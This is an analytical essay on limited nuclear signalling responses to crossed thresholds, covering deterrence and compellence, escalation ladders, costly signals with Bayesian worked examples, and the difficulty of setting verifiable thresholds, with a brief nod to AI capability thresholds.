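# Limited signalling responses to crossed thresholds in nuclear deterrence, and their application to AI

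## What a limited signalling response is

A limited signalling response is a small or symbolic act that a state prepares in advance and carries out if an opponent crosses a certain threshold. It is meant to show intent and leave the opponent a chance to stop, not to win a battle. A threshold is a point in the opponent's conduct beyond which the state says or implies that it will respond, and a "red line" is a threshold that the state has declared openly. Most of the thinking on such responses comes from nuclear strategy. France plans for a single nuclear strike as a "final warning" before any larger one. During the Cold War, NATO's possible responses to a Soviet attack included a nuclear explosion set off as a demonstration.

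### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means using a threat to dissuade someone from an act. Eckhard Lübkemeier (2025), in *Mapping the Realm of the Unknown*, a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, points out that if the opponent acts anyway, the state that made the threat can still carry it out, both to make the opponent stop and to make its later threats more believable. A state uses a limited signalling response at this stage, when deterrence has failed once and it is trying to restore it before the damage grows.

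In Lübkemeier's account, whether a threat works depends on a balance of force and a balance of resolve. Force is the military means each side has, and resolve is a state's willingness to bear costs and risks over the matter in dispute. Each side can only estimate the other's resolve, so a threat's credibility is the degree to which the opponent believes the state would carry it out. A state with weaker forces can make up part of the gap by convincing the opponent that it cares more. A small act, such as one explosion over open water, may help with this. It barely changes the balance of force, so any effect it has is on the opponent's estimate of resolve.

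In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, his term for using a threat to make an opponent do something. The two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A state deters by setting up a threat, such as a minefield, and waiting, so the opponent decides whether anything happens and when. To compel, the state must itself start something that will stop, or become harmless, only if the opponent gives way. It therefore has to set a deadline that gives the opponent time to comply but is not so distant that he has no need to, and it has to make clear how much it wants. Schelling observed that "Stop where you are" is simple, whereas "go back" raises the question of how far.

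In Schelling's terms, a limited signalling response begins as a deterrent threat and becomes a compellent one when the opponent crosses the threshold. Lübkemeier acknowledges this distinction but does not adopt it, because he sees restoring deterrence as the aim of any nuclear use in war. That is a fair description of the aim, but Schelling's terms better convey the difficulty, since an opponent who has already crossed must now halt or reverse something he chose to do, probably in full view of his own public.

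Deterrence and compellence both need an assurance, the promise that harm will not follow if the opponent complies. The threat "one more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes he won't be shot if he stops. A deterred opponent can see the promise being kept as long as he stays back and nobody shoots, but a compelled one has to trust that his first concession will not bring a second demand. A government that has just set off a nuclear weapon may find it hard to gain that trust.

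### Denial, punishment and escalation

Strategists usually follow the American political scientist Glenn Snyder in dividing deterrence into denial and punishment. Deterrence by denial aims to convince the opponent that the defending forces will stop him from getting what he wants. Deterrence by punishment threatens massive damage to his population and economy. Lübkemeier argues that these two types leave a gap, and adds a third, deterrence by escalation. The state tries to get the opponent to retreat by sharply raising the damage he expects he may suffer if he keeps fighting, without trying to wear down his forces or striking his civilians. It can do this through demonstrative use, a nuclear explosion placed so that the opponent sees it but suffers little or no damage, or through selective use, a small number of nuclear strikes on real targets chosen mainly for their political effect.

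Suppose an army is advancing on a river. A defender who relies on denial destroys the bridges and the tank columns so the army cannot cross. A defender who relies on punishment destroys a city in the attacker's homeland. A defender who relies on escalation sets off one nuclear weapon high over the sea, or hits a single airfield. The army can still cross the river, but its leaders now have to consider that crossing could lead to nuclear war.

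The example also shows how signalling differs from fighting a nuclear war. Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a state gets nothing from brute force until it fights, while its ability to cause pain works best as a threat it never has to carry out. Planners who mean to fight with nuclear weapons work out how many targets they have to destroy, while planners of a signal use a very small part of the power to hurt to draw attention to the rest, and their success depends on what the opponent decides. In practice the distinction is less clear. Lübkemeier concedes that his three modes overlap, and a strike on a supply route would slow an army down whatever its purpose, which the opponent would have to guess from seeing the explosion.

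Lübkemeier argues that a signal has a chance of working only if the state sending it keeps its war aims limited, which rules out overthrowing the opponent's government. The state must also choose an act strong enough to show resolve without being unduly provocative, and soften it with political and military moves towards a settlement. He cites the strategist Desmond Ball's well-known objection that if both sides are sensible enough to agree on a stopping point in the middle of a nuclear exchange, it is difficult to see why they would have begun one. The objection is strong, but it weakens if the war began because one side misjudged the other's resolve, since a signal could then correct that mistake. Lübkemeier thinks a signal is unlikely to work, but he defends trying one because he considers the alternatives worse once deterrence has failed.

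### Massive retaliation and flexible response

Limited responses came out of dissatisfaction with massive retaliation, a much blunter threat. In January 1954 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles (1954), explained in his speech *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* that the United States could not afford to match Communist forces wherever they might attack. Security was costing more than $50 billion a year, and the projected budget deficit for 1953 was $9 billion. The government had decided to rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate at once, with means and at places of its own choosing. This policy became known as massive retaliation, a name that sounded more automatic than Dulles wanted. He soon told reporters, as TIME recorded in *STRATEGY*, that he had never promised instant retaliation in every case and that the essential thing was to have the capacity for it.

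The threat was most plausible while the Soviet Union could do little damage to the American homeland. It became less plausible as the two sides approached mutual assured destruction, in which each has nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could then inflict intolerable damage in return. A nuclear threat then has what Lübkemeier calls a self-deterrent effect, meaning that the state making the threat has good reason to fear carrying it out. The effect is worst when the state is protecting an ally. If the ally is losing and the state has no limited options, the state can only strike massively and risk national suicide, or break its word and lose the war.

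An opponent can exploit this by taking small steps, knowing that no single one is worth a nuclear war. Schelling discussed this approach under the name "salami tactics". A child told to stay out of the water first dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no step differs enough from the last to plainly call for punishment. In the same way, an opponent may probe a border, call the incident an accident if he meets resistance, and carry on if he does not.

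A little arithmetic makes the trade-off plain. Let *p* be the opponent's estimate of the probability that the state will carry out its threat, *D* the damage he would then suffer, and *G* what he stands to gain. In the simplest model the threat deters him if

*p* × *D* > *G*.

Massive retaliation makes *D* enormous, but for a small offence *p* may fall close to zero. A limited response has a far smaller *D* and a higher *p*. A state that carries one out also hopes to raise the opponent's estimate of *p* for the larger strikes that could still follow. Explaining why it would have this effect requires the idea of costly signals, which are acts that a state without resolve would be less willing to perform.

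The same formula also gives an argument against limited responses. If *D* is a thousand times *G*, any *p* above one in a thousand is enough, so the opponent hardly needs to believe the threat. Lübkemeier quotes a similar point from Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, who said that five per cent credibility would deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five. On this view, the demand for limited options came at least as much from within the alliance as from any Soviet doubt about the threat. The protecting state wanted a response it could bear to carry out, and its allies wanted to believe that it would do so. Against a small offence, however, the threat may not have even five per cent credibility, so salami tactics remain a problem for Healey's argument.

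NATO's answer was flexible response, which its ministers adopted in December 1967. It added smaller threats to the one very large threat Dulles had relied on. NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) provides for direct defence at the level of fighting the enemy has chosen, deliberate escalation to weaken his will to continue, and a general nuclear response as the last resort. These correspond closely to denial, escalation and punishment. The examples of deliberate escalation range from opening another front without nuclear weapons, to demonstrative use of nuclear weapons, to selective nuclear strikes on military targets. An ordered list like this, from mild steps to extreme ones, is called an escalation ladder. NATO also wanted to keep a potential attacker from predicting with confidence which response he would meet.

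### From a statement to a nuclear strike

The mildest response is a statement. In 2026 Russia sent NATO a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic note, about its Baltic territory of Kaliningrad, as London Business News reported in *Putin adviser threatens 'pre-emptive' nuclear strike if NATO troops enter Ukraine*. NATO replied and denounced what it called irresponsible nuclear rhetoric. Statements take little effort and are frequent. George Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, classes most of them as "allusions", which remind others that a state has nuclear weapons but make no specific or imminent threat to use them. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich finds one serious threat, in September and October 2022, when Russian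 lines in Ukraine were collapsing and American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at up to 50 per cent if the collapse became dramatic and threatened Russia's hold on Crimea.

States can also signal by moving their forces or changing their readiness. In *Nuclear Signalling Between NATO and Russia* (2018), John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, says a state in a crisis can signal by raising its readiness, deploying weapons from reserve, or mating stored warheads with their missiles or aircraft. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including some nuclear ones. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, later explained that Washington wanted Soviet intelligence to notice this and was far from deciding on nuclear war. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, France sent two more nuclear-armed submarines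 to join the one already on patrol. President Macron did not announce the move, but he meant the Russians to notice it.

Perkovich calls such acts gestures and distinguishes them from real preparations. A gesture is meant for the opponent to see. A government that intended to use nuclear weapons would probably hide its preparations so that the opponent could not strike first. Visibility therefore suggests that an act is a gesture, but not reliably, because a state may also disperse its weapons simply to protect them.

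A missile launch is a stronger signal. Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles during its crisis with India in May 2002, and the Indian foreign ministry replied that it was not particularly impressed. In November 2024 Russia struck a Ukrainian city with the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, which carried no nuclear warhead in that attack. Minic (2025), writing for the French institute Ifri, sees this launch as the culmination of a Russian effort to rebuild the credibility of its deterrence after months of Western steps that Moscow regarded as escalation.

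A demonstrative explosion and a strike on a military target are stronger signals than a missile launch, but no state has ever fired a nuclear warning shot in a crisis. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon against an adversary since 1945, and no leader has ever done so in a conflict where the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons. There have been many nuclear tests. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, gives a count of 2,055 by eight countries, the latest of them, as of January 2026, by North Korea on 3 September 2017. Tests show what a weapon does, and they may impress a rival, but they do not show how a government would react to an explosion in the middle of a war. The evidence on limited nuclear responses is therefore indirect, and comes from plans, crises in which states used milder signals, war games, surveys and theory.

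### Six steps from threshold to answer

A limited signalling response involves six steps, and the plan can fail at any of them. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would work about one time in four. These figures are only illustrative, but a plan can look sensible at every step and still be likely to fail.

1. **Threshold.** The state decides which conduct will trigger a response, and how much of this to tell the opponent. Some vagueness is unavoidable. No government goes to war, as Schelling remarked, the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border.

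2. **Detection.** The state has to establish that the opponent has crossed the threshold, and that he did so on purpose. An opponent who is testing a commitment has every reason to make his move look like an accident.

3. **Authorisation.** Someone with the authority to do so orders the act. Nuclear forces must never fire without such an order and must always be able to fire once it comes, and measures that serve one of these requirements tend to weaken the other. In an alliance there is also the question of whom to consult.

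4. **Act.** The state chooses the form, the place and the size of the response, and any message to go with it. If the act is too weak the opponent may take it for hesitation, and if it is too strong he may take it for the start of a general attack.

5. **The opponent's reading.** The opponent has to notice the act and work out what it means. Even the first of these can go wrong. During the crisis of 1986–87 between India and Pakistan, a leader of the Pakistani nuclear programme gave an Indian journalist an interview that contained a nuclear warning. The journalist spent several weeks looking for a better price for it, and the warning reached India late.

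6. **The opponent's answer.** The opponent may stop, carry on as before, reply with a limited act of his own, or escalate. The state that began the sequence does not control this step. It takes only one side to start a total war, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959, but two to keep a war limited.

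## How a limited act can change an opponent's decision

Strategists have two explanations for how a single nuclear explosion could make an opponent expect worse to follow. Schelling held that the explosion creates a danger of general war that neither side fully controls. Later signalling theorists, including the political scientist James Fearon, reasoned that a warning works if the decision to give it raises the opponent's estimate of the defender's resolve. One act can do both, but the loss of control that creates the danger also makes it harder to send a clear message.

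### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling observed that "we may retaliate" is usually a weak threat. It shows that the government is still free to choose, and the opponent can guess how a frightened government will decide. The threat becomes much stronger if the final decision is partly out of the government's control. War might then start through a false alarm, panic, a misread message or an officer acting on delegated authority, so the opponent has to fear it even if he is sure the defender doesn't want it.

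Schelling gives the example of a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. Nobody believes the threat, but if he starts rocking the boat, the companion has a reason to row, because the boat may capsize even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper further down, where a climber may slip and drag down the adversary roped to him.

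A government can't raise this risk by announcing it. Schelling mocked the idea of telling an enemy that one was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The government has to do something that makes everyone less sure the war can be kept limited, such as introducing a new kind of weapon. In his analysis, a limited nuclear strike on enemy territory therefore both causes direct damage and adds to the risk of general war. Even a victim who sees no sense in all-out war will probably respond, and the exchange may then taper off or escalate sharply.

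Schelling worked this out in an imaginary case. A European country with a modest nuclear force wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. It threatens terrible damage, and Moscow ignores it because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. So the country sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each with a nuclear warhead and a random device that may set it off over a city, over farmland or over nothing much. Moscow still has no reason to think the country wants a general war, but it has to consider whether anyone can prevent one in these conditions. The sooner it leaves Hungary, the sooner the risk ends. Schelling meant this as an analogy for less dramatic actions, such as sending an armoured column towards Berlin.

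The risk in such a scheme builds up over time. A 1 per cent chance of war each week becomes about 4 per cent over a month and 41 per cent over a year. The opponent must therefore be able to comply quickly, and the risk must be small enough for the defender to bear while the opponent decides. In ordinary deterrence an excessive threat may do no harm, since the defender doesn't carry it out if it works. But a threat of Schelling's kind creates a risk of war as soon as the defender begins it, and if it is too big it may start the war before the opponent has had time to give way.

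The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that Schelling and his colleagues often relied on a simplistic reading of history, including the history of accidental war. He points to work by Kori Schake and Marc Trachtenberg that treats wars nobody wanted as largely a myth. If they are right, the risk of accidental war, on which Schelling's mechanism depends, was smaller than he supposed. But the signal depends on the risk the opponent perceives, and a lucky escape need not reduce that. Schelling compared a crisis that ends without war to one round of Russian roulette, because surviving it is no good reason to think the game is safe.

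A more practical difficulty is that governments work hard to convince everyone that they firmly control their nuclear weapons. Schelling accepted that no government would advertise its lack of full control over its own actions, but he thought it didn't need to. In his view, even a calm and orderly government makes decisions imperfectly in a crisis, because the outcome may depend on who is in the room and which studies the staff have finished.

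### Nuclear use as bargaining

Schelling put these ideas to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961. West Berlin lay a hundred miles inside East Germany, and far larger Warsaw Pact forces surrounded it. If those forces destroyed an American division on the autobahn, Kennedy would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and how. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis*, which Gavin quotes at length, Schelling doubted that an early threat of full-scale nuclear attack would be credible. He also doubted that using nuclear weapons across the region to win the battle would serve much purpose, because the fighting would either pause or escalate into general war.

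Schelling recommended planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". He thought the target mattered far less than what Soviet leaders would conclude from the detonation. In his view, using one weapon differed from using a thousand mainly in the risk it conveyed, the precedent it set and the terms it implied for ending the war. According to Gavin, Schelling wanted the United States to be ready to carry out a demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

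This fits the general argument of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. Anne-Marie Slaughter's introduction to the Veritas paperback edition traces that argument to the point that victory in a great nuclear war would be hard to tell from cataclysm, so the main use of force is bargaining. Schelling's view also implies that a side may gain from starting a limited war it doesn't expect to win, because even limited fighting carries a small probability of a massive war.

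The paper went to Kennedy at his family's house in Hyannis Port. A *Memorandum for the President* (1961) recommended it as "very intelligent" and criticized the Defense Department for still having "a hideous jump" between conventional warfare and one all-out blast. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the paper had deeply impressed the president.

Paul Nitze, a senior defence official who advised Kennedy throughout the crisis, opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter on his part in these events. He called their use a mug's game and explained why in a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would answer with twelve. Sooner or later someone would decide that signalling was beside the point and that the real advantage lay in a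 first strike.

Brodie was far more hopeful in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*. He thought that using tactical nuclear weapons was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it, because Soviet leaders evidently dreaded general war as much as the Americans did. They had been reluctant to push hard over Berlin and had backed down in haste over Cuba. But neither side used a nuclear weapon in those crises. The crises are good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the first explosion, and much weaker evidence of what they would have done after it, which is what Nitze's objection is about.

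### Sunk costs and tied hands

A government that is bluffing can make the same statements as one that intends to act, so an opponent learns more from a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal costly.

A leader sinks costs by giving up something now that he won't get back, whatever happens later. Mobilising troops is the standard example, because the money is spent whether or not there is a war. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through. He might promise in public to defend a province, so that voters will punish him if he gives it up. Fearon called these later penalties audience costs. The leader suffers them only if the opponent doesn't give way and he then breaks his word.

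In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, since a leader who can no longer back down will fight if the opponent stands firm. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that real military moves are seldom purely one type. Mobilisation costs money but also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. When he included both effects in one model, he found that leaders could bluff.

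A nuclear warning shot would also combine sunk costs with tied hands. Its sunk costs would be the condemnation of other states, perhaps the loss of allies, and the chance of an immediate nuclear reply, much more than the price of the warhead. It would tie the leader's hands if he announced that larger strikes would follow, because doing nothing further would then make him look worse than if he had never fired. Schelling's shared danger can also serve as a cost. A state that cares little about the dispute should be less willing to risk general war over it, so an act that frightens both sides may also show the opponent how much the state cares.

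A signal that burdens its sender is evidence of resolve only if the burden is heavier for an irresolute government than for a resolute one. For example, a government about to lose everything may fire a warning shot because it has little left to protect, yet still be unwilling to take the next step.

### A worked example

Suppose an opponent is advancing and has to decide whether to go on. He gains 10 if the defender yields, loses 40 if the defender escalates, and gets 0 by stopping. If *q* is his estimate of the chance of escalation, going on is worth, on average,

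10 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q* = 10 − 50*q*.

This is above zero only while *q* is below 0.2, so he stops if *q* is higher. Schelling's general formula for the smallest risk that will deter is 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the opponent's possible loss divided by his possible gain. Here *X* is 4, so the formula also gives 0.2.

A simple model has two types of defender. If the opponent continues, a resolved defender will escalate and an irresolute one will yield. The opponent believes there is a 0.15 probability that the defender is resolved. At that probability, his expected payoff from continuing is 2.5, so he continues.

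Now the defender fires a warning. The opponent believes that a resolved defender would do this with probability 0.8 and an irresolute one with probability 0.2. Picture a thousand such crises. In 150 of them the defender is resolved, and 120 of these defenders fire. In the other 850 the defender is irresolute, and 170 of these fire. The opponent has seen a shot, so he is in one of 290 cases, and in 120 of them the defender is resolved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this in one line:

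(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41.

Going on would now cost the opponent nearly 11 on average, and he stops.

The opponent still thinks the defender is probably bluffing. But the warning only had to raise his estimate of the probability that the defender is resolute above 0.2, and it would have done so even if irresolute defenders fired 56 per cent of the time. An unreliable signal may therefore be enough when the opponent was already close to stopping. If the prize were bigger, the probability needed to stop him would be higher.

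A state that tells the world it will answer a crossed threshold with a warning, and then hesitates, ends up worse off than if it had announced no plan, because the opponent expects a warning and learns from its absence. The defender does not fire in 710 of the same thousand crises, and is resolved in only 30 of those. Silence therefore lowers the opponent's estimate that the defender is resolved from 15 per cent to about 4.

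The example first fails if both types of defender fire equally often. If each type fires with probability 0.8, 120 resolved defenders and 680 irresolute ones fire. The opponent's estimate that the defender is resolved stays at 0.15, so its decision doesn't change. This may happen with acts that demand little of the defender, such as the missile tests that failed to impress India in 2002. It may also happen with a very grave act if the opponent thinks that any government in the defender's place would have done it, or that officers were following a plan drawn up years before.

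Schelling's mechanism can make such a signal work. Suppose the shot reveals nothing about resolve but creates some chance that the war will get out of hand if the fighting continues, even under an irresolute defender. The total risk of escalation is then 0.15 plus 0.85 times that chance, and it passes 0.2 once the chance is about 6 per cent. In his book Schelling wrote of threatening an enemy with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, which would fall just short here. To influence the opponent, the defender would have to accept about a one-in-seventeen chance of a catastrophe it did not want.

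### Why stopping has to be safe

The same warning can also fail if the opponent would lose too much by stopping. Suppose he would lose 30, through anger at home or the further demands he expects. Going on is still worth 10 − 50*q* to him, so he now stops only if his estimate, *q*, exceeds 0.8. The warning raises it only to 0.41, so he goes on. To raise it above 0.8, the defender would need an act that resolved defenders perform about 23 times as often as irresolute ones. It is hard to think of such an act short of large-scale war.

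A defender in this position does better to reduce what the opponent would lose by stopping. With the original warning, the opponent gives way if he expects to lose less than about 11. A face-saving formula or a narrower demand that cut the loss from 30 to 10 would therefore persuade him to stop, even if a much larger explosion might not.

The opponent may also fear that the defender will attack him whatever he does. If he puts the chance of this, should he stop, at *r*, stopping is worth −40*r*, and the warning works only if

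*q* > 0.2 + 0.8*r*.

At 0.41, this requires *r* to be below about 0.27. An opponent who sees a one-in-three chance that the warning shot is the start of a general attack will not stop because of it, and may well strike first.

Half of a threat is therefore the assurance that the danger will end if the opponent complies. In Schelling's imaginary cases, the opponent can see that this assurance is genuine. In one, the missiles over the Soviet Union stop when the troops leave Hungary. In another, a little black box that may start a war on any day keeps running until the opponent complies. Schelling preferred arrangements that the defender could not reverse on its own, so that only the opponent's withdrawal would end the danger. Otherwise the opponent might hold out, hoping the defender would lose its nerve first.

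A single explosion cannot be switched off. The opponent has to infer from the accompanying message, and from what the defender's other forces are doing, that its own actions will determine whether another follows. If the defender disperses its missiles at the same time to protect them, this may strengthen the threat but undermine the assurance that the opponent can prevent another explosion.

Robert Jervis, who was broadly sympathetic to Schelling, noticed this tension in Schelling's work. In a passage Gavin quotes, Jervis observed that Schelling stressed the danger of inadvertent war and the need for reassurance when writing on arms control. When writing on deterrence, Schelling stressed that looking weak invites attack. Gavin takes this as a sign that the two goals are irreconcilable. A warning has a narrower purpose and needs both threat and reassurance. The arithmetic above suggests that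 a defender can't make up for missing assurance by being more frightening.

### How large the act should be

The strategist Herman Kahn drew up an escalation ladder of 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), an essay on American pressure on North Vietnam, groups him with Schelling among analysts of demonstrative force in those years. The ladder crosses the nuclear threshold at rung 21, with an "exemplary" use of nuclear weapons in a local war. Rung 26 is a demonstration attack on the opponent's homeland, for instance on an empty desert or high above a city. The next three rungs are exemplary attacks on military targets, on property such as dams and bridges, and on population. Reciprocal reprisals come at rung 31.

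Kahn's demonstration attack is a form of demonstrative use, while an exemplary attack is a form of selective use because it destroys something to make a point. Kahn's ladder places every strike on a superpower's homeland above the use of nuclear weapons on a distant battlefield, so Schelling's proposed demonstration on Soviet soil would have skipped several rungs. The ladder is useful as a list of choices, but the opponent may not have the same one in mind.

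A strike that is too large, or aimed at the wrong target, may look like the start of general war. Schelling's case for a limited reprisal assumed that the victim would recognise it as an isolated act, not part of an attack on its ability to retaliate. This is a reason not to hit missile bases, early-warning radars or command posts, however few weapons are used. Gavin doubts that the Soviets could have made the distinction in 1961, when they would have found it hard to judge the purpose and size of an attack and would have had an enormous incentive to retaliate massively.

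If the act is too small, it may look timid. An opponent could reason that a government prepared for general war would not have aimed its first shot at the sea, and that this government badly wants to avoid the next step. In the example, irresolute defenders would then be more likely to fire than resolved ones. If the two probabilities are reversed, so that resolved defenders fire with probability 0.2 and irresolute ones with 0.8, the warning lowers the opponent's estimate that the defender is resolved from 15 per cent to about 4.

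Schelling would reply that the defender's reluctance is no secret and need not matter. The country sending missiles over the Soviet Union doesn't have to show that it is resolved to take a final act, because its pressure comes from events that nobody fully controls. This does answer the objection, but an act that reveals more reluctance has to create more danger to work, and the defender shares that danger. If the opponent now puts the chance of deliberate escalation at only 4 per cent, the risk of the war getting out of hand has to be about 16 per cent before he stops, up from 6 per cent before.

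Schelling also preferred modest threats because threats sometimes fail. The defender may have misjudged the opponent, or the opponent may be unable to halt its forces in time. Suppose the defender gains 10 if the opponent stops, gets nothing if the defender yields, and loses 40 if the defender escalates. Threatening certain escalation is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20 per cent. Threatening a one-in-five risk of escalation, which is just enough to make this opponent stop, is worthwhile if that chance is below about 56 per cent. In Schelling's model, a defender can scale down its threat by making a terrible punishment less likely or a certain punishment smaller, with much the same result.

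Robert Powell, who modelled both strategies using game theory, reached a similar view. In brinkmanship, states put pressure on each other by raising the risk of an unlimited nuclear exchange. In limited retaliation, which Powell (1989) modelled in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, states inflict limited damage to make the threat of more damage credible. The states in that model take turns and are unsure about each other. In a later book, Powell showed that the two strategies are fundamentally similar.

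A chapter of *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* explains that a limited sanction leaves the victim with something to lose, and that his fear of losing it may restrain his reply. A victim who has lost 5 per cent of what he values could still lose the other 95 per cent, while one who has lost everything has little reason to hold back. On this view, a small act is compatible with resolve, because it works through the opponent's fear of the further damage the defender could still do.

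In the equilibria of Powell's 1989 model, states tend to prefer the smaller and less destructive options. This partly answers the charge of timidity, since a resolute state may also prefer small strikes, but it does not show that a real opponent will interpret one correctly. Powell also found that smaller options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. For example, with invented figures, a state whose only option is national suicide might use nuclear weapons in one crisis out of a thousand, but in one out of ten if it had an option that seemed survivable. The average damage could still fall, but only if most of those exchanges stayed small, which Nitze refused to assume.

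The closest thing to a large-scale trial of graduated pressure was the American bombing of North Vietnam. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence and a protégé of Schelling, helped to plan it on the principle that measured, rising damage would persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. *Coercive Diplomacy* suggests that some officials may have thought they were repeating the success of the Cuban missile crisis. The campaign failed. It was not a nuclear case, and the danger of general war, on which Schelling's theory relies, was remote. But North Vietnam's leaders did notice the bombing. They were not prepared to give up their aim, and an opponent in that position can see stopping as worse than almost any damage that further bombing might do.

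## Setting a threshold and verifying that it has been crossed

An opponent can respond appropriately to a warning only if they know which of their actions provoked it. If the two sides disagree about where the threshold was or whether it was crossed, the opponent may see the warning as an unprovoked attack.

### Four conditions

A state that plans a limited signalling response needs a threshold whose location both sides know. The state must be able to observe a crossing and attribute it to a particular opponent, and that opponent must know that the state observed it. An AI capability threshold would have to meet the same conditions.

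The least obvious requirement is that the opponent knows the state saw him cross the threshold. If he believes he acted in secret, he will not expect a response, and when one comes he will look for another explanation. At worst, he could conclude that the state has started a war. Silence can also mislead him, because while the state is still checking its evidence, he may think it saw everything and decided not to respond.

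In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, although President Kennedy had warned in September that "the gravest issues would arise" if it did. American aircraft photographed the sites in mid-October, but Soviet leaders did not know they had been found until Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island on 22 October. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, notes that Kennedy also settled attribution in advance in that speech. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. Moscow could not then have avoided responsibility by blaming the Cubans. But the rule would also have applied if a local officer had fired a missile without orders, and Sagan calls the threat risk-prone.

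Some thresholds meet all four conditions easily, and others meet hardly any.

| Threshold | Do both sides know where it lies? | Can the state observe a crossing? | Can it attribute the crossing? | Does the crosser know the state saw him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Usually | Yes |
| Tanks crossing a recognised border | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missiles hidden in a third country | If the state has declared it | Only with good intelligence | Usually | Only if the state says so |
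| Loss of "a large part" of a country | Roughly | Yes | Yes | He sees the advance, but not the line |
| Economic strangulation | No | Slowly, through its effects | Often in dispute | No |
| Danger to the state's existence | No | By no agreed test | Depends on the cause | No |

Thresholds are easier to set and verify when a state defines them by an opponent's acts. Tanks, for example, are hard to hide and even harder to disown, although Russia did take Crimea in 2014 with soldiers who wore no insignia. Thresholds defined by consequences are harder because the opponent controls its own acts but cannot see how close they bring the other side to collapse.

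### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan has relied on thresholds of the hard kind. General Khalid Kidwai, who directed the military body that manages the country's nuclear weapons, told two Italian physicists visiting Islamabad that Pakistan would use the weapons only if its "very existence" as a state was at stake (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002, *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*). He gave four cases: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its land or air forces, strangles its economy, or destabilises it politically, for instance through large-scale subversion.

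Territory is the easiest of these to observe, since both armies know where the front is. But Kidwai did not say how much territory counts as a large part, so India could keep capturing towns without knowing whether the next one would cross the threshold. Military losses are harder to observe, because Pakistan knows how many of its aircraft can still fly while India can only estimate. India might destroy enough aircraft in one morning to cross the threshold without realising it.

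Economic strangling takes months and has many possible causes. A naval blockade would be obvious, but a collapse in trade might result as much from Pakistan's own policies as from India's. Subversion is hard to attribute. India would deny it, and Pakistan has enough internal conflict that its leaders could sincerely blame India for unrest India did not cause.

The visitors asked Kidwai whether his conditions were too broad and vague, and how he judged the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. He replied that rational decision-making would keep both countries away from the nuclear threshold, as it had during the Cold War. When they asked about an escalation ladder, he said Pakistan had options for its nuclear response but insisted that nuclear war would not happen. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini thought the combination resembled a local doomsday machine and found it far from reassuring.

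Kidwai's answer works only if India can tell where the thresholds are, because even a rational government can't reliably avoid crossing a threshold it can't locate. These thresholds are so vague that India's only safe course is to avoid any serious fight with Pakistan, which is presumably what Pakistan wanted.

### Clear thresholds and vague ones

A state that says exactly where it will respond also reveals where it will not, so an opponent can use Schelling's salami tactics, advancing in small steps that stop just short of the line. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, treats each step as a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent. The defender must then accept the change or try to reverse it, perhaps by force.

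The political scientist Dan Altman gives the example of an armed criminal and a rich man with a wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over. He can also simply grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. Altman points out in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) that in this last case the criminal doesn't need a credible threat to make his gain, and the victim would have to start the violence to reverse it.

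Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. No third party has fired a shot in that time to defend the victim of such a seizure, which is discouraging for any state that sets a threshold on behalf of an ally.

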